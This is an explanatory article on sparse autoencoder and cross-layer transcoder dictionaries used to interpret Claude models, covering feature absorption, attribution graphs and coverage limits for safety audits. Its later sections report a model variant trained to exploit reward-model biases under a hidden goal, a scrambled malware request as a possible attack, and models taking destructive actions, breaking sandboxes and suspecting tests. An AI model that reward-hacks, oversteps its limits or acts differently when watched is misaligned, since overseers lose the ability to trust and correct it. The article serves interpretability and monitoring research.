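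But the combinations only partly reproduced the original directions, so a latent may also contain something specific to rugby. The experiment did not test whether GPT-2 uses the parts separately, so the model may still use a latent that can be split as a single unit.

Uniqueness depends on which dictionaries are compared. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size and found a similar decoder direction for 94% of latents. Paulo and Belrose found much less overlap between training runs, but their matching test was stricter. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a unique and complete set of atomic units, but they studied only two models.

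### Why the "starts with S" latent missed "short"

A larger dictionary can also make a broad latent less reliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a Gemma Scope latent that seemed to respond to words starting with S. It was active on most of these words but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead, and it also supplied the information that the word starts with S. The researchers call this "feature absorption".

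Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty just as the "blue square" latent does, because one latent that combines "starts with S" and "short" adds less to the penalty than two separate ones. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off whenever the word is "short", or the SAE would add the "starts with S" direction twice.

To check that the model relied on the "short" latent for spelling, Chanin and colleagues removed its contribution from the activations. This reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. That component was small, but the latent was about five times as active as the "starts with S" latent usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of the feature.

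Absorption can occur even when an SAE has enough latents to represent every feature. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. But when one feature appeared only together with a more common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent stayed off whenever both were present.

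In real models, absorption was more frequent in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. The researchers found it in every SAE they tested, including L1-penalty and TopK types. They counted only cases where the broad latent was completely off and one other latent had by far the largest effect, so they probably missed many others. Later tests in *SAEBench* (2025) and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measure how much of the first-letter direction each latent supplies, which also captures cases where the broad latent is active but too weak.

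The same relationship exists between London and its boroughs, since text about Camden is also about London. A larger dictionary that gains a Camden latent would cover more of the boroughs, but that latent could absorb the London direction, and the London latent could then stop responding to text about Camden. The L1 penalty used for Sonnet encourages this absorption, but nobody has published a test for it in the Sonnet dictionaries.

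Absorption may also help explain why Sonnet's brain sciences latent was inactive on a passage about nerve fibres, although its label may have been too broad.

### What a 60% coverage figure means

A dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. A latent that reliably detects Camden can be used to monitor text about Camden even if another dictionary divides London differently. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. When they used single latents to predict labels such as a review's sentiment, the best size varied between datasets. Their methods can't determine in advance which size to use.

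Bhalla and colleagues argue that if a dictionary reconstructs a circle well, its latents must preserve the circle's shape, even if no single latent reveals it. Two training runs could divide the same circle in different but equally valid ways, which may be one reason their latents don't match. The researchers therefore look for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. On artificial data, this method recovered the shapes they had put in. On real models, they consider it unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things, but they know of no better option.

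These results make a coverage figure harder to interpret. Suppose one dictionary represents the days of the week with four latents along two axes, and another has one latent for each day. Both can reconstruct all seven days exactly. But on the test used for the boroughs, the first would score 0%, because each of its latents responds to three or four days, and the second would score 100%. A dictionary with 14 latents, one for the early and one for the late part of each day, would also score 100%.

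London's boroughs are a definite list, so the percentage that had a latent, about 60%, is well defined. The percentage of Sonnet's London features that the dictionary had found may not be, because there may be no fixed number of those features. Sonnet might represent a borough partly by its position on a continuous map of the city. A larger dictionary could then have latents for more boroughs because it divided that map more finely, without capturing any information that the 34M dictionary lacked. Latents that captured new information could also raise the percentage, so a researcher would have to check whether adding the new borough latents to the 34M dictionary improved its reconstruction.

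## Claude 3.5 Haiku: studying a model with an incomplete dictionary

Researchers can use a dictionary without knowing whether a complete one exists. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study that used a dictionary it knew was incomplete to try to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model at the time, arrived at particular answers. The results are good evidence that partial coverage can be enough to discover how a model does something, but much weaker evidence that it is enough to check whether a model is safe.

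### Latents that write to several layers

The Sonnet SAEs showed which concepts were present at one layer, but not how the model got from one concept to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had explored transcoders for this purpose in 2024. Because a transcoder imitates what an MLP block computes, its latents describe steps in the computation.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer $\ell$, the strengths of the latents and the predicted output are

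$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}^{1\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{1} + \dots + \mathbf{W}_{dec}^{\ell\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. $\mathbf{W}_{dec}^{k\to\ell}$ contains the directions that latents at layer $k$ add at layer $\ell$.

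This design addresses Templeton and colleagues' worry about features spread over several layers, since a single CLT latent can represent a feature's contributions to all of them. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder directions. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 at each of four layers. Four separate latents have a total length of 4, while one latent that writes to all four layers has a length of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$.

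Ameisen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced them all with latents in the first layer.

Fewer steps also make missing latents less of a problem, since one gap can break a whole chain. If each of seven dictionaries had an independent 90% chance of containing a Copenhagen latent, the chance that all seven contained one would be only 48%.

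The simpler explanation may leave out a real interaction. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and latents for the two places then reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT hides this, so if the model works this way, the CLT describes its mechanism wrongly.

### Size, cost and accuracy

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. The table describes the largest CLT for each model.

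| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training text | about 3 billion tokens | about 16 billion tokens |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's dictionary had fewer latents for the whole model than Sonnet's largest had for one layer. The totals are not directly comparable, because one CLT latent can replace several single-layer ones. Haiku's dictionary was also trained on text from fine-tuning, unlike the Sonnet SAEs.

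Ameisen and colleagues gave no compute figure for Haiku but estimated the compute needed for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A CLT with 2 million latents for the 2B model, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at half its maximum speed. One with 5 million latents for the 9B model, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations and about 3,800 hours. That is less than 2% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, judging from the figures for Gemma Scope.

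Haiku's largest CLT had six times as many latents as the second example and was trained on about five times as much text. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as Gemma 2 9B, training the CLT would have taken about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly half the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, so the real figure could be quite different.

Each CLT latent needs extra decoder directions, but Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs needed far fewer latents, so they did as well as separate transcoders for the same compute, and better on some measures.

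To see how much of the computation the CLT captured, the researchers ran the small research model with the CLT's predictions in place of its MLP outputs. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher. Haiku's CLT had nearly twice the reconstruction error, and errors can accumulate from layer to layer, so the 50% figure is weak evidence of how often the tokens would match for Haiku.

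### Error nodes

A replacement that is wrong half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back whatever the CLT gets wrong:

$$\mathbf{y}^{\ell} = \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} + \mathbf{e}^{\ell}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{e}^{\ell}$ is the error. The researchers also fix the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at their original values. The result reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly because the researchers add the errors back, so the match is not evidence that the CLT's explanation is right.

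They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the errors. Arrows show how much each node contributes to another. An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the dictionary does not explain where the error came from.

Suppose a latent that promotes the answer "Austin" receives 6 units of input from Texas latents, 2 from latents about capitals and 2 from error nodes. The graph then explains 80% of that latent's input. Ameisen and colleagues averaged these shares over a graph, giving more weight to influential nodes, to get a completeness score. A stricter replacement score counts only the influence on the output that can be traced through the graph all the way back to the prompt.

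On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the research model's CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders did about as well on completeness, at 0.78, but their replacement score was only 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the difference. If a graph accounts for 80% of the input at each step, it accounts for 64% of the influence over two steps but only 41% over four. In the Copenhagen example, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

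### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. In one example, they gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They initially expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

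In the graph for "rabbit", however, latents for the sound of "it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" latents then promoted the word at the end of the line. In the graph for the earlier word "like", the same latents activated others that respond to comparisons, which suggests that the planned rhyme also influenced the middle of the line.

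The researchers tested this explanation on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, Haiku ended the line with "habit". Adding a latent for "green" made it end the line with "green", and making the change at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a latent for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. These tests support the main claim even though the graph was incomplete, because they measured what the original model wrote.

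The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the dictionary may lack latents for some planned words, in which case the missing plan would be part of the error nodes. The researchers left the question open. A follow-up could test only poems ending in words whose planning latents had already been found elsewhere. If half of those poems still showed no plan, missing latents would be a less likely explanation.

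Error nodes can also hide almost the whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues studied a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for malware that would search for passwords. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see latents related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them. They were not surprised, because the CLT's training data probably included little text like this.

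### The case for working with partial coverage

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they described only a small part of what the model was doing. The estimate is their own judgement on prompts they chose. It doesn't measure the dictionary's coverage, because missing latents are only one reason a graph can fail to give insight.

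Another reason is that the method doesn't explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" partly because of a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as the correct year. That step depended on attention, so adding latents for the MLP blocks would not have revealed it.

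Still, researchers can make discoveries with an incomplete dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Showing that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance takes only a few suitable latents and an experiment that confirms their effect.

Lindsey and colleagues also argue that the hardest part of studying a model will often be thinking of the right hypothesis. A linear probe can test for a planned rhyme, but someone first has to suspect that one exists. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team set out to show that Haiku didn't plan its rhymes, but found that it did. Even a partial dictionary can reveal such surprises, which researchers can then investigate with simpler tools.

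The method is also fairly quick once the dictionary exists. Lindsey and colleagues found that, when the method worked, a trained researcher could sometimes spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually had the overall picture in one or two hours. But Anthropic noted that these times were for prompts of only tens of words, while modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning.

Researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the approach, and published their work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the latents of language models.

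### What an auditor could miss

The argument is weaker when the task is to show that a model has no dangerous behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method would very likely miss important computation in a safety audit, and that finding no problem should change an auditor's opinion only slightly.

One of their examples does show that the method can find something relevant to safety. The researchers studied a variant of Haiku trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured adding an extra rhyme about the task after a poem. Latents related to the biases were active in every conversation with the assistant, and suppressing them reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, so the example doesn't show how often an audit would find one that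 nobody suspected.

The gaps may also be largest for the prompts where an auditor most needs an explanation. The scrambled malware request is a possible attack, and its activations are harder to reconstruct because it is unlike ordinary training text. An average reconstruction error of 21.7% is therefore a poor guide to how much a dictionary reveals about unusual prompts.

The parts that a graph does explain can also be misleading. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a small artificial model whose computation was known. A CLT could replace a multi-step process with a sum of single-step processes that gave the same result. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this, and there is preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models.

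When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Dallas latents activating Texas latents, which helped produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas latents with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that Haiku used the intermediate step. The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which is less certain because a CLT could learn such a shortcut even if the model doesn't use it.

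Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same changes to the research model and to its replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they agreed less in later layers. Larger dictionaries seemed to do slightly worse on this test, although they had lower reconstruction error.

Adding latents can also make a mechanism harder to recognise. The researchers chose twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no latent that was active on all of them, and the latents became more specific as the dictionary grew. They therefore grouped related latents by hand, which takes time and may lose information. An auditor would have to find the whole group to know when the model was about to say "during".

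### Dictionaries on Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic has continued to use dictionaries on more capable models. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic calls SAE latents and attribution graphs "practical tools for investigating model behavior". That description concerns how useful they are rather than how much of the model they cover.

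*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to identify latents that affected the model's output. These latents had labels including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The dictionary therefore contained some latents relevant to safety, but neither this list nor the earlier one for Sonnet shows how many were missing.

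In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware the actions were transgressive. Such an investigation starts with an action that researchers have already seen. If the dictionary lacks a relevant latent, they lose a clue, but they still know about the action and can try other methods.

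Missing latents matter more when researchers monitor a model for behaviour they have not yet seen, because nothing else may alert them to it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic supplements interpretability with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. But Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict from tests.

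None of these accounts gives a figure for the share of a model's concepts that a dictionary covers, and complete coverage is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, after its disappointing results on detecting harmful intent.

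One of Lindsey's reasons is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate monitors that inspect a model's activations. Researchers don't need to know how many features a model has to measure how often such a monitor catches known cases of bad behaviour, though the result may not apply to kinds of behaviour they have never seen.
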